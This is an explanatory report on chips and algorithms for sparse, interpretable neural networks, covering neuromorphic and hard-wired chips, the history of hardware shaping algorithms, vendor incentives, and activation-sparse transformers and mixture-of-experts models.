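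Researchers from Intel and two universities adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2 chip (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*). The model keeps a running state that it updates at every token, instead of using attention as a transformer does. Most of its weights can take only three values: a positive number, its negative, or zero. About 35% of these three-valued weights are zero.

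The table compares text generation for one user at a length of 500 tokens. The Jetson is a small Nvidia computer for use outside data centres.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-valued, 370 million | Loihi 2 (estimate) | 41.5 | 0.41 |
| Three-valued, 370 million | H100 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Transformer, 370 million | H100 | 22.4 | 5.5 |
| Llama-style, 400 million | Jetson | 14.3 | 0.72 |
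| Qwen2, 500 million | Jetson | 13.4 | 0.79 |

The comparison with the H100 overstates Loihi's advantage. An H100 can read 370 million 16-bit weights about 4,500 times per second, so at 22 tokens per second it spent nearly all its time on something else, such as starting kernels. On a 16,000-token prompt, the H100 processed 84,600 tokens per second with the three-valued model, compared with an estimated 6,632 for Loihi, and used about a quarter as much energy per token.

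Abreu and colleagues implemented only one block of the model on a single chip and estimated the whole model's speed from preliminary tests, some on a 32-chip system. The model's zero weights also contribute little to the result. They save some energy, but storing only the nonzero weights and their positions would take 7.5 times as much memory as storing the full three-valued matrix.

At a density of 0.001, the sparse format would instead need about 86 times less memory than the full matrix, if its size shrank in proportion to the number of nonzero weights. Loihi 2 keeps all its weights in the cores, so memory limits the size of the model it can hold, and a very sparse network would use that memory much more efficiently than this one does. The experiment covers running a model, not training one.

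A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture, can also give each connection its own path. The fixed sparse matrices for reservoir computing mentioned earlier ran on FPGAs. Users can replace the model by rewiring the chip, but the switches that allow this take up area and slow the circuits, so a chip made for one particular network can be faster and denser.

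### Weights fixed in the wiring

Taalas, a Canadian startup, makes chips that each run one particular network. Its HC1, announced in February 2026, has the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, built into its circuits.

In principle, a zero weight on such a chip needs no circuitry. Suppose an output is 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0*x*<sub>2</sub> + 5*x*<sub>3</sub>. A general-purpose chip must handle any three weights, so it needs three multipliers or a way to find the nonzero weights. If the weights are fixed, the designer can leave out the second multiplier, the wire that brings *x*<sub>2</sub> to it, and one input of the adder. The chip also needs no memory for the positions of the nonzero weights, because each wire already runs from the right input to the right output. At a density of 0.001, this saves the 11 or more bits per weight that other designs store.

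Long wires would remain a problem. In the layer with 65,000 inputs and outputs described earlier, each input feeds about 65 outputs that may be anywhere on the chip. The designer must fit those 65 wires for each input, but not the additional wires that a general-purpose routing network would need.

The saving also depends on how the manufacturer makes each new chip. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that Taalas needs about two months to turn a new model into working hardware. Such a short time suggests that the company reuses most of the chip's layers and changes only some of the wiring. A reused layout has a place for every weight, including the zeros, so a very sparse model would waste most of those places. To avoid that waste, Taalas would need a different layout for readable networks, or a program that packs the nonzero weights into the available places.

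The HC1 itself runs an ordinary dense model. According to company figures reported by the electronics news site CNX Software (2026), it produces close to 17,000 tokens per second, about 10 times as fast as a Cerebras chip, with a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the cost to build. These gains come from fixing the weights and storing them in very few bits. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that the HC1 uses 3-bit and 6-bit weights and that the next generation will use 4 bits. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the design uses no stacked memory or liquid cooling. A multi-chip version for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, has only been simulated.

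Eight billion weights is more than a hundred times the number of nonzero weights in the largest models that Gao and colleagues could keep readable, so capacity would not prevent building a readable model this way.

The main drawback is that nobody can train or correct the chip. If people inspecting a model found a faulty circuit, they could not remove it without making a new chip. The HC1 does allow low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product the chip adds to a fixed weight matrix. These let an owner adjust the model's behaviour, but the product usually has no zeros. Adding an adapter to a sparse model would connect every input to every output again, which might make the model harder to read. Fixed weights make most sense for a small model with a lasting job, such as detecting a particular kind of text. General-purpose models go out of date quickly, and Llama 3.1 was a year and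 a half old when the HC1 appeared.

### Extropic's Z1

The startup Extropic builds chips whose wiring physically limits each unit to a few connections. Its Z1 chip consists of p-bits, circuit elements that switch at random between two states. The states of a p-bit's neighbours, multiplied by adjustable couplings, determine how likely each state is. Each p-bit has 16 couplings to nearby p-bits. Much of the chip's energy saving comes from keeping the wires few and short.

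In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* introduced language models designed for the Z1 chip. A transformer needs definite numbers, but a p-bit's output is random, so the method averages the states of p-bits over time and uses bundles of them to represent small whole numbers. Each unit in the network has four inputs with 4-bit weights. The models use a modified form of attention that covers only nearby tokens, which suits the chip's local wiring. FPGAs on the same circuit board carry out the operations that the Z1 cannot.

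Four inputs per unit is about as few as the sparsest readable networks have. In a layer 4,096 units wide, that would be a density of 0.001. However, Gao and colleagues' training method can place a connection anywhere in the matrix, while a Z1T model is limited to the connections that the silicon provides.

Extropic has trained models of several sizes and published the weights of one of the larger ones. It has also shipped an earlier chip, the X0, to early users in a desktop system, according to its Z1 announcement (Extropic, 2026). The claim of a more than hundredfold gain in energy efficiency rests on estimates comparing the energy that Z1 chips and FPGAs would use to generate text with that of an H100.

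The meaning of this gain depends on what the H100 is running. If it runs the same sparse network, part of the gain only reflects how badly GPUs handle scattered weights. Competing with dense models would require a hundredfold saving over a dense model of equal loss. The FPGA also affects energy use more than the p-bits do at present. According to MindStudio, a software company that reviewed the work, this conventional helper chip does most of the computing and uses over 95% of the system's energy. If so, even a Z1 that needed no power would reduce the total by less than 5%, and further savings would have to come from moving work off the FPGA or making it more efficient.

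The training results may be more useful than the chip for work on readable networks. Extropic varied the number of connections in models similar to GPT-2 and found that loss fell predictably with more compute, much as in dense transformers. It has released the training code, which other researchers could use to estimate *r* at far lower densities than earlier scaling studies covered. They could also search the released model for circuits to see whether four inputs per unit make a network readable when the chip, rather than training, determines where those inputs come from.

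## Past cases of hardware and algorithms shaping each other

Most chips that can skip scattered zeros come from startups, specialist companies and research groups. Nvidia and Google, two of the largest makers of chips for training, build theirs around dense matrix multiplication. Readable networks would have a much better chance of competing if either company set aside chip area for skipping scattered zeros. Both have made comparable changes before, but mostly for operations that already took up much of their users' computing time. Researchers whose ideas ran badly on existing chips usually had to adapt those ideas to the hardware.

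### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that poor hardware has delayed good ideas by making them look like failures. In her terms, an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if other ideas are better.

Neural networks are the standard example of an idea that researchers had decades before they had a chip that suited it. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, briefly recounted their history in a talk in Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026). The training algorithms existed in the 1980s, and large collections of labelled images existed by the late 2000s. In 2012, two Nvidia GPUs trained AlexNet, the image network that set off the deep-learning boom, in about two weeks.

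Hooker worries that specialised chips make unusual ideas harder to try. An idea that does not fit a chip built for matrix multiplication may run so slowly that researchers drop it before they learn how good it is. Few researchers can build their own chip, which by Hooker's figures cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years. Hooker also expected chips to support unstructured sparsity soon, but six years later Nvidia's matrix units still cannot skip scattered zeros.

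Hooker's example of a recent idea with bad luck is the capsule network, an image-recognition design from 2017. An ordinary unit outputs a single number, while a capsule outputs a list of numbers that should describe one object or part of an object, including its position and size. Capsules in one layer pass information to the next as follows:

1. Each capsule multiplies its list by a small matrix for every capsule in the next layer. The result is its "vote" on what that capsule should output.
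2. Each capsule in the next layer takes a weighted average of the votes.
3. The program gives more weight to votes that agree with the average, then computes the average again. It repeats this several times for every image.

Supporters hoped that capsules would also make networks easier to interpret, because each one would stand for a recognisable thing.

*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes two Google researchers' attempts to run capsules quickly. The operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Software for those chips relies on a small set of hand-tuned kernels, none of which suited capsules. Programs that generate new kernels were not good enough either. In one test on an ordinary convolution, a standard image operation, an hour of searching produced a kernel eight times slower than it should have been. The best solution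 they found was to assemble capsules from existing operations, which moved about 100 times as much data as necessary.

Gao and colleagues likewise trained their sparse models without sparse kernels, though AI systems that write kernels may now reduce the disadvantage of methods that lack them.

### Objections to the thesis

Later experiments suggest that capsule networks had worse problems than slow kernels. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 versions and found no sign that the networks divided images into objects and parts. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer became active, because the training signal faded before it reached the rest. The best capsule network classified 60% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, compared with about 90% for the best conventional networks. Many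 researchers had tried to improve capsules despite the slow kernels, so neglect does not explain the result.

Faster chips might have let researchers try more repairs, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Hooker acknowledges this difficulty, which affects every claim that a good idea lost the hardware lottery.

A more general objection is that neither the winning methods nor the chips are arbitrary. The blog post *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues that successful methods adapt the same basic principles of learning to whatever hardware exists, and that physical constraints explain why GPUs look as they do. Its author admits to overstating the case for effect. The post also argues for sparse weights, on the grounds that the patterns a network has to learn probably involve few connections, so fitting a dense network to them on a GPU adds overhead. Scaling laws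 for sparse weights put this overhead at only about a factor of two at the densities tested so far.

A third objection is that dense networks may have succeeded on merit, because they kept improving as researchers gave them more computing power. If everyone uses the same kind of chip, each improvement also helps everyone. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind engineers, discuss this objection on the blog *Computer Architecture Today* and reply that this success can hide better alternatives. Researchers avoid other kinds of hardware because the software does not support them, and nobody writes the software because so few people would use it.

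Vendors have little reason to break this cycle. When someone in the Singapore audience said that GPUs limit which algorithms people invent, Dally answered that Nvidia considers this "a very good thing". He replied "Why would we want to?" when asked whether there was a way to break the pattern.

Sparse networks with scattered weights would lose speed on any chip. But when arithmetic is the bottleneck, research designs reach about two to five times the sparse efficiency possible on an H100, because Nvidia chose to favour dense arithmetic even more strongly than physics requires.

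### When vendors changed their chips

Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs in 2017, five years after AlexNet, with the Volta generation. Demand was already clear, as Nvidia's data-centre chip sales had nearly tripled, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). Electronic Design's *Nvidia's Latest Chip Aims Five Thousand Cores at Deep Learning* put the cost of developing Volta at around $3 billion. Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president, told AIwire (2017) that Volta was "a completely different processor" from the previous generation.

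Nvidia's engineers could calculate the benefit of Volta's matrix instruction in advance. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs (Dally, 2023, *Hardware for Deep Learning*). One 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy used for the arithmetic. The matrix instruction performs 128 operations at once, using 110 picojoules, which reduces the overhead to about a quarter of the energy used for the arithmetic. Almost every customer benefited because almost all neural networks multiply matrices.

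The same reasoning favoured smaller number formats. A 16-bit multiplier takes up about a fifth of the area of a 32-bit one and uses less than a third of the energy. The only doubt was whether networks would still learn with less precise numbers. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) showed that many kinds of network could train with 16-bit numbers without losing accuracy, and that individual operations ran two to six times as fast on Volta.

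Nvidia built 4-bit matrix units into its GPUs before there was public evidence that 4-bit numbers worked for long training runs. Its researchers published a method in 2021 that gives each small group of numbers its own scale, and then built a test chip that ran BERT with negligible loss of accuracy. Blackwell GPUs, announced in 2024, have 4-bit matrix units. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) then reported that a model with 12 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, closely matched an 8-bit version. As late as October 2026, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) said that its conclusions might not hold for larger production runs. Nvidia's risk was limited because the 4-bit units would have been useful for running finished models even if training with them had failed.

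Slides by Dally that the National Academies published divide Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain in speed per GPU over 12 years into these parts:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 32 times |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 times |
| Better manufacturing | 3 times |
| 2:4 sparsity | 2 times |
| Two large chips in one GPU | 2 times |

The slides list 2:4 sparsity at its full theoretical value, although few customers use it. Even at that value, sparsity contributed far less than number formats and instructions, which help dense networks.

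Nvidia had been trying to do better than 2:4 sparsity. Dally helped write a 2015 paper showing that most of a network's connections can be removed without losing accuracy, and he spent the next four or five years looking for ways to exploit this in hardware. In Singapore, he said several of his own published ideas were bad. SCNN, the chip with the large crossbar, did "almost exactly the wrong" thing because it scattered its results across memory after multiplying, when each number takes more bits than the inputs did. Nvidia eventually chose a fixed pattern because it made the computation regular again.

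The history of 2:4 sparsity is evidence that irregular sparsity didn't lose only through bad luck, since Dally, the leading vendor's chief scientist, worked on irregular sparsity for years. But his team was designing for pruned networks, in which at least a tenth of the weights are usually nonzero. Skipping zeros could save far more when only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, but the team had no useful language models that sparse to design for.

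Google's TPUs devote some chip area to irregular work. They contain SparseCores, small processors that Google first built for recommendation models, which choose videos and advertisements. These models store enormous tables, with a row of numbers for every item. For each user, the chip must fetch a few rows from scattered places and combine them. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that SparseCores speed up such models five to seven times and use about 5% of the chip's area and power.

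Google knew its recommendation models would use SparseCores. These models made up 61% of the work on its TPUs in 2016, and still about 25% on one generation in 2022, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Jouppi and colleagues know of no other company's AI chips with anything like a SparseCore.

A weight-sparse layer also needs data from scattered addresses, but SparseCores do little arithmetic. The four on a TPU v4 can process 512 numbers at a time, while its matrix units have 131,072 multipliers. At equal clock speeds, *e* would be at most 0.004. Google has since used SparseCores for other tasks, such as finding the largest values in a list, which would also help with sparse training.

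### When researchers changed their algorithms

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running state, so they can't process token 500 until they have processed token 499. If a training program processes 64 texts together and reloads the recurrent weights at each step, it performs only about 64 operations per byte loaded, far too few to keep an H100's matrix units busy. A transformer avoids this problem by training on every position at once.

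In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues reported better translations than the best recurrent system with about a seventh of the training compute. They estimated compute from GPU time, so the figure reflects both a better algorithm and a better fit to the chip. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) compared transformers and recurrent networks with equal numbers of weights, which removes the effect of chip speed. Both predicted tokens early in a text about equally well, but transformers predicted later ones better. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the transformer the ultimate winner of the GPU era and credits its fit to the hardware. Kaplan's result suggests hardware fit is only part of the explanation.

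Transformers spread quickly because they needed no new chips. The first ones were trained on GPUs without matrix units, and the matrix units that Nvidia and Google had designed for earlier kinds of network happened to suit transformers very well. Jouppi and colleagues report that transformers made up 21% of Google's TPU workload fifteen months after the paper introducing them was published. By 2026 their share was 74%, while recurrent networks had fallen below 0.5%.

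Mamba-2 shows how a small restriction can turn an awkward computation into matrix multiplication. The original Mamba, from December 2023, is a modern relative of the recurrent network. Its state did not fit matrix units, so most of the work ran on slower circuits. In May 2024 Tri Dao and Albert Gu simplified the update so that, within each group of channels, one number *a*<sub>t</sub> controls how much of the old state survives:

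*h*<sub>t</sub> = *a*<sub>t</sub>*h*<sub>t−1</sub> + *B*<sub>t</sub>*x*<sub>t</sub>, and *y*<sub>t</sub> = *C*<sub>t</sub> · *h*<sub>t</sub>

Here *x* is the input, *h* the state and *y* the output, while *B* and *C* control what enters and leaves the state. Writing out the third output gives:

*y*<sub>3</sub> = (*C*<sub>3</sub> · *B*<sub>3</sub>)*x*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>(*C*<sub>3</sub> · *B*<sub>2</sub>)*x*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>(*C*<sub>3</sub> · *B*<sub>1</sub>)*x*<sub>1</sub>

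Every output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, so the GPU can compute a whole stretch of text as a matrix multiplication and pass only the final state to the next stretch. The core computation became two to eight times as fast. The new form is less flexible, but Dao and Gu used some of the speedup to make the state much larger. Sparse networks might gain speed in a similar way by accepting limits on where connections can go.

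FlashAttention (2022) computes the same result as standard attention but does the work in a different order. The standard method writes a score for every pair of tokens to main memory, then reads them back. FlashAttention processes the scores tile by tile in on-chip memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores all the scores at once. In one test by Dao and colleagues on an A100, it did 13% more arithmetic but moved about one-ninth as much data, and ran nearly six times as fast. It appeared five years after the transformer, although the hardware would have allowed it sooner.

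Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, also moved towards larger units. DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) selects blocks of 64 consecutive tokens because a GPU can load a block in one piece. DeepSeek's V3.2 model, later that year, went back to selecting individual tokens. The GPU still reads a reasonable amount from each address because each token's stored entry contains several hundred neighbouring numbers, whereas a single scattered weight provides only one.

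Depthwise convolutions show why counting only arithmetic can be misleading. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution combines all the channels of an image, while a depthwise one filters each channel separately, and a simple second step then combines them. For 256 channels, the two steps together reduce the multiplications at each position from 589,824 to 67,840, almost ninefold. But in the depthwise step, each input value the chip loads is used in only 9 multiplications instead of 2,304, so loading data from memory becomes the limit on speed.

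In *EfficientNetV2* (2021), Tan and Le replaced depthwise convolutions in the early layers of an image network with ordinary ones. The network then needed about two thirds more arithmetic, yet a V100 GPU processed about 40% more images per second. Depthwise convolutions remain useful on phones, where computing power is more limited. They are also a form of weight sparsity, since a depthwise convolution is an ordinary one in which every connection between different channels is zero. Although this pattern is completely regular, it lost much of its theoretical advantage on a GPU.

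### Mixtures of experts

Both the software and the hardware changed for mixtures of experts. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues at Google built recurrent language models with up to 137 billion weights, most of them in experts that any given token did not use. Their main difficulty was that each expert received too few tokens. If a batch has 4,096 tokens and each goes to 2 of 64 experts, an expert gets 128 on average, too few to keep an H100's matrix units busy. Combining batches from many GPUs helps, but then the GPUs must send tokens to each other at every mixture-of-experts layer.

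Early systems gave every expert the same number of places for tokens, so they dropped tokens when a popular expert was full and filled unused places with zeros. MegaBlocks (2022) arranged the experts' work as one large block-sparse multiplication, in which each expert can have as many blocks as it needs. It dropped no tokens and trained models up to 40% faster than the best earlier library. Trevor Gale, its lead author, had earlier led the work on Sputnik, the 2020 kernels for scattered weights. In MegaBlocks he used block sparsity, which matrix units could run efficiently.

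By 2024, the benefit of mixtures of experts was well established. Google's *Switch Transformer* (2021) had reported training up to seven times as fast as a dense model with the same computing resources. Nvidia's NVL72, announced in 2024, connects 72 GPUs in one cabinet, compared with eight in a typical H100 server, which lets many more experts exchange tokens over fast links. Nvidia advertised it with results for a mixture of experts with 1.8 trillion weights. Large dense models also need several GPUs, so mixtures of experts were not the only reason for the design.

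Hardware now affects how sparse mixture-of-experts models should be. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) compared 1,942 model designs for small devices and found that the best share of active experts depends on which part of the hardware is the bottleneck.

### OpenAI's block-sparse kernels

OpenAI tried to make sparse weights popular in December 2017. Its *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* announced fast kernels for weight matrices made of 8 by 8, 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 blocks, and invited other researchers to explore what the kernels made possible. OpenAI's researchers used the kernels to train recurrent networks with almost 20,000 units, five times as wide as dense networks with a similar number of weights.

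The kernels were much faster than dense ones at high sparsity, but the networks were only slightly better. With about 100 million weights, the error in predicting text fell by 1%, from 1.059 to 1.048 bits per character. In classifying film reviews, the error rate was 5.01%, compared with 5.91% for the best earlier method. Durk Kingma, one of the developers, told The Register that the team did not yet have a definitive view of when the kernels would help (*OpenAI uses cunning code to speed up GPU machine learning*, 2017).

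The kernels also came out at a bad time. OpenAI had demonstrated them mainly on recurrent networks, which transformers were about to replace. Nvidia's new Volta GPUs had raised peak speed on dense matrices about sixfold, but the fastest version of the kernels did not run on them, according to OpenAI's documentation. Researchers could get a larger gain by buying a new GPU than by redesigning their networks. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, records the last change to the code in June 2023.

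Block sparsity remained in use in attention. OpenAI's *Sparse Transformer* (2019) used it, and some GPT-3 layers had similar sparse attention patterns, though GPT-3's weight matrices were dense.

### What would persuade a vendor

The cases differ in how much people knew before they acted:

| Case | Who changed | Evidence or demand beforehand | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | Vendors | Fast-growing sales for deep learning | 5 years after AlexNet |
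| 4-bit numbers | Vendor | Predictable savings and a test chip | 3 years after Nvidia's scaling method |
| SparseCore | Vendor | Most of Google's own workload | In its first training chip |
| 2:4 sparsity | Vendor | Pruning results, little demand | 5 years after the pruning paper |
| Transformers | Researchers | Better translation for less compute | 15 months to 21% of Google's workload |
| Mamba-2 | Researchers | Known speed of matrix units | About 5 months after Mamba |
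| Mixtures of experts | Both | Up to 7 times faster training | 7 years from large models to NVL72 |
| Block-sparse weights | Researchers | About 1% better text prediction | Not widely adopted |

Algorithms can change within months, while new hardware takes years and usually follows demand. Hardware support for 2:4 sparsity is the exception because it came before demand, and its low use gives vendors a reason to be careful about adding another sparse feature.

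These cases are a biased sample, because people write histories of ideas that succeeded and of failures at famous laboratories. An idea that someone abandoned after a week because it ran slowly leaves no record, so we cannot tell from these cases how often good ideas are abandoned because of hardware. The cases probably also make new hardware look easier to establish than it is. Jouppi and colleagues mention more than 100 startups that set out to build chips for neural networks, and most do not appear in accounts like this one.

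A simple calculation shows how much demand a vendor would need. Suppose it gives a share *A* of a chip's arithmetic area to a special unit, and this unit runs one kind of work *S* times as fast as before. All other work slows down because it has less area. If the special work previously took up a share *W* of the chip's time, the total time changes from 1 to:

(1 − *W*)/(1 − *A*) + *W*/*S*

SparseCore takes up about 5% of the chip's area and speeds up the special work sixfold, so it saves time overall if *W* is more than about 6%. Recommendation models were far above this threshold. A greater speedup would barely lower it, because the unit can't save more time than the special work originally took. A vendor therefore wouldn't gain by giving 5% of a chip's area to work that takes up less than 5% of its customers' time.

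Weight-sparse networks take up almost none at present. A vendor might still invest if it expected their use to grow once they ran faster, but it would need evidence, most usefully a measurement of *r* at a density near 0.001 in a model large enough to be useful. Even on the optimistic estimate given earlier, a sparse model would take four times as long as its dense equivalent to process large batches on a chip designed for scattered weights. Developers put up with years of awkward software to get the sevenfold speedup from mixtures of experts. Sparse weights offer no comparable speedup, so the demand would have to come from people who want readable models enough to pay extra for them.

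Interpretability alone is unlikely to create enough demand for a general-purpose chip. Readable networks are easiest to justify in uses that need little computing, such as a small model that explains how a larger one handles deception. Even if many developers adopted such models, they would occupy a tiny share of the world's GPUs. Readable general-purpose models could occupy a much larger share, but developers would first need chips that make them affordable. A law requiring readable models in some high-risk uses could create demand before those chips exist, but lawmakers would probably want to see capable readable models first.

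A developer that designs its own chips would not need a market for them. Google could build SparseCores because it owned both the chips and the recommendation models. Hooker's figure of $30 million to $80 million is several years old, but it would be a small part of a leading laboratory's budget. Dally estimated that a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years of work and said that the arithmetic is the easy part. Most of the work goes into the memory system, the on-chip network and everything else around the arithmetic.

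Readable networks are more likely to benefit from a feature that a vendor adds for another purpose, as transformers benefited from matrix units. For example, faster access to scattered memory addresses would also help recommendation models and sparse attention. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write software for sparse hardware before the hardware is widely available, partly because the software creates a market for it. In 2023, Dally listed sparsity at lower densities than 2:4 as a future direction, so a working program with measured results might influence which pattern Nvidia chooses. In the longer term, he wants GPUs to include blocks that a compiler can turn into custom circuits for each program. A small group of users could then have their own sparse hardware without persuading Nvidia to build it, but he says the idea is far from ready.

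## Interpretability without sparse weights

Interpretable networks would not need new hardware if they could keep dense weights. Some researchers train models in which very few neurons are active at a time, or in which every prediction passes through labelled concepts. Others analyse ordinary models, and in late 2026 several of them argued that the neurons in these models are already interpretable. Both approaches need far less compute than training with sparse weights, but neither lets researchers trace a behaviour to individual connections as directly as a weight-sparse circuit does.

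### Wide layers with few active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models with unusually wide MLP blocks. In their main model, a block processes each token as follows:

1. It multiplies the token's 256 activations by the input matrix, which gives a value for each of 8,192 neurons.
2. It replaces negative values with zero and keeps only the 8 largest.
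3. It multiplies the output weights of those 8 neurons by their values and adds up the results.

The idea is that neurons have to specialise when so few can be active. The researchers trained 35 models at seven widths. At each width, four models had different limits on the number of active neurons and one had no limit. Each learned from about 4.9 billion tokens of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

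To measure readability, the researchers had another language model read the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and describe what activates it. The model then used its description to judge whether each of 20 new passages activates the neuron. Half of them do, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. The score is the share of passages judged correctly, averaged over 100 random neurons.

| Model | MLP neurons | Active neurons | Score |
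|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Most of the gain comes from limiting how many neurons are active, since width alone raises the score only slightly. The researchers examined 20 random neurons by hand, and each responded to a recognisable concept, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

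Small groups of these neurons can account for single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, it keeps about 95% of that probability. For 15 of the 16 prompts tested, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to do this, with a median of 12.

These circuits explain less than those of Gao and colleagues. Each covers a single prompt instead of a task and leaves out the attention heads. The lines between neurons in the circuit diagrams show measured effects rather than individual weights, because every neuron still has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, nearly all nonzero. A small circuit may also be only one of several ways the model reaches an answer. In one case, three neurons were enough to predict the next word, "mirror", but without them the model still gave the word about 90%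 of its usual probability.

### What wide layers cost

The dense model with equal loss has 1,024 neurons per block, and its two MLP matrices take about 520,000 multiplications per token. The sparse model's input matrix alone takes 2.1 million, because the program must compute all 8,192 values to find the 8 largest. The output matrix takes another 2.1 million, or only about 2,000 if the program skips the inactive neurons. The sparse MLP therefore needs about 8 times as much arithmetic as the dense one, or 4 times with skipping. The attention weights are the same size in both models, so the ratio for a whole layer is smaller, at 5.7 times, or 3 times with skipping.

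Training could take even less compute. For a given token, a neuron outside the top 8 does not affect the loss, so its weights have no gradient. Training an MLP block takes six matrix products, three for each of its two weight matrices, and only the first has to cover every neuron. If the program skipped the inactive neurons in the other five, the sparse MLP would need only 1.3 times as much arithmetic as the dense one. GPUs are slow at this kind of skipping, but adjusting for that with the sparse efficiency of about 0.016 estimated earlier from the TwELL kernels would raise the ratio to only about 1.7.

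These ratios are based on arithmetic counts, not measured running times, but even 5.7 is far below the 100 to 1,000 estimated for sparse weights. If costs fall 13-fold a year, models that cost 3 to 6 times as much as dense ones would trail them by about 5 to 8 months.

The main doubt is whether the ratios would hold for larger models. The Sparse Transformer has five layers and was trained only on children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues note that a model this small cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world, so its neurons may be readable partly because they represent simple things.

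The researchers fitted a formula for the loss *L* to their 35 models:

*L* = 1.696 × *M*<sup>−0.038</sup> × *K*<sup>−0.015</sup>

Here *M* is the number of MLP neurons divided by the model's width, and *K* is the number of active neurons. Halving *K* raises the loss by about 1%, and doubling *M* lowers it by 2.6%. To keep the loss constant when *K* falls by some factor, *M* must grow by about that factor to the power 0.4. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore requires *M* to be about 2.3 times as large.

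Starting from a dense model requires a larger increase in width. If all 1,024 neurons of the dense model count as active, the formula gives a factor of 7, close to the 8 in the experiment. A large model might have 32,768 neurons per block. Limiting it to 8 active neurons would take about 28 times the width, and therefore about 14 times the MLP arithmetic even with skipping. This extrapolation is very uncertain because a range of 14 to 82 times the width is consistent with the confidence intervals for the two exponents. A large model might also stay readable with more than 8 active neurons, in which case it would need less extra width.

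Very wide layers also leave some neurons almost unused. With 16,384 neurons and 8 active at a time, 22.9% almost never fired, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

Some evidence suggests that larger models tolerate sparse activations better. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, trained models in which the input to every weight matrix is sparse. The quality gap between these models and dense ones narrowed as the models grew, and hardly depended on the amount of training text. But the gap grew nonlinearly with sparsity, so results at moderate sparsity are a poor guide to models that use 8 neurons out of 8,192. The work was also intended to improve efficiency, not interpretability.

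Sparse inputs could reduce the remaining computation in a wide layer. If three quarters of the inputs to the Sparse Transformer's MLP blocks were zero and the program skipped them, the blocks would need about as much arithmetic as those of the dense model. But each token has its zeros in different places, so a GPU would benefit mainly when generating text for one user.

### Experts and labelled concepts

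A mixture of experts can have a wide layer without computing every neuron. Its experts together form one very wide MLP, but each token activates neurons only in the experts it is sent to. If the Sparse Transformer's 8,192 neurons were divided among 16 experts and each token were sent to two of them, the model would compute 1,024 neuron values per token, as many as the dense model of equal loss. However, the loss would probably rise, because some of the 8 most relevant neurons for a token might be in the other experts.

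MoE-X, a 2025 mixture-of-experts language model, is designed to make neurons readable. It uses ReLU inside each expert and preferentially routes each token to the experts in which it will activate the fewest neurons. Its developers tested it on chess and ordinary text, and reported lower perplexity than GPT-2's and neurons that were easier to interpret than the features of sparse autoencoders.

Monet, a mixture-of-experts language model from 2024, has experts so small that each can specialise in a narrow topic. Each layer stores two sets of 512 half-experts and can pair any half from one set with any half from the other, which gives 262,144 experts. The largest version has 4.1 billion weights, and its developers describe its benchmark scores as competitive with those of dense models of the same size. People can inspect which experts a token uses and switch some of them off. The developers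 did this to remove knowledge of particular subjects and programming languages, with little effect on other abilities. Monet therefore shows where some of a model's knowledge is stored, which a circuit for one small task does not, but it does not show the steps that lead to an answer, because the weights inside the experts are dense.

Gao and colleagues would like to combine experts with sparse weights. Weight sparsity allowed their models to have more nonzero activations before neurons began serving unrelated functions. They think experts could similarly allow more nonzero weights, since each token would use only some of them. If a density of 0.01 were enough, a chip that multiplies by all the zeros would do 100 multiplications for each nonzero weight, compared with 1,000 at a density of 0.001.

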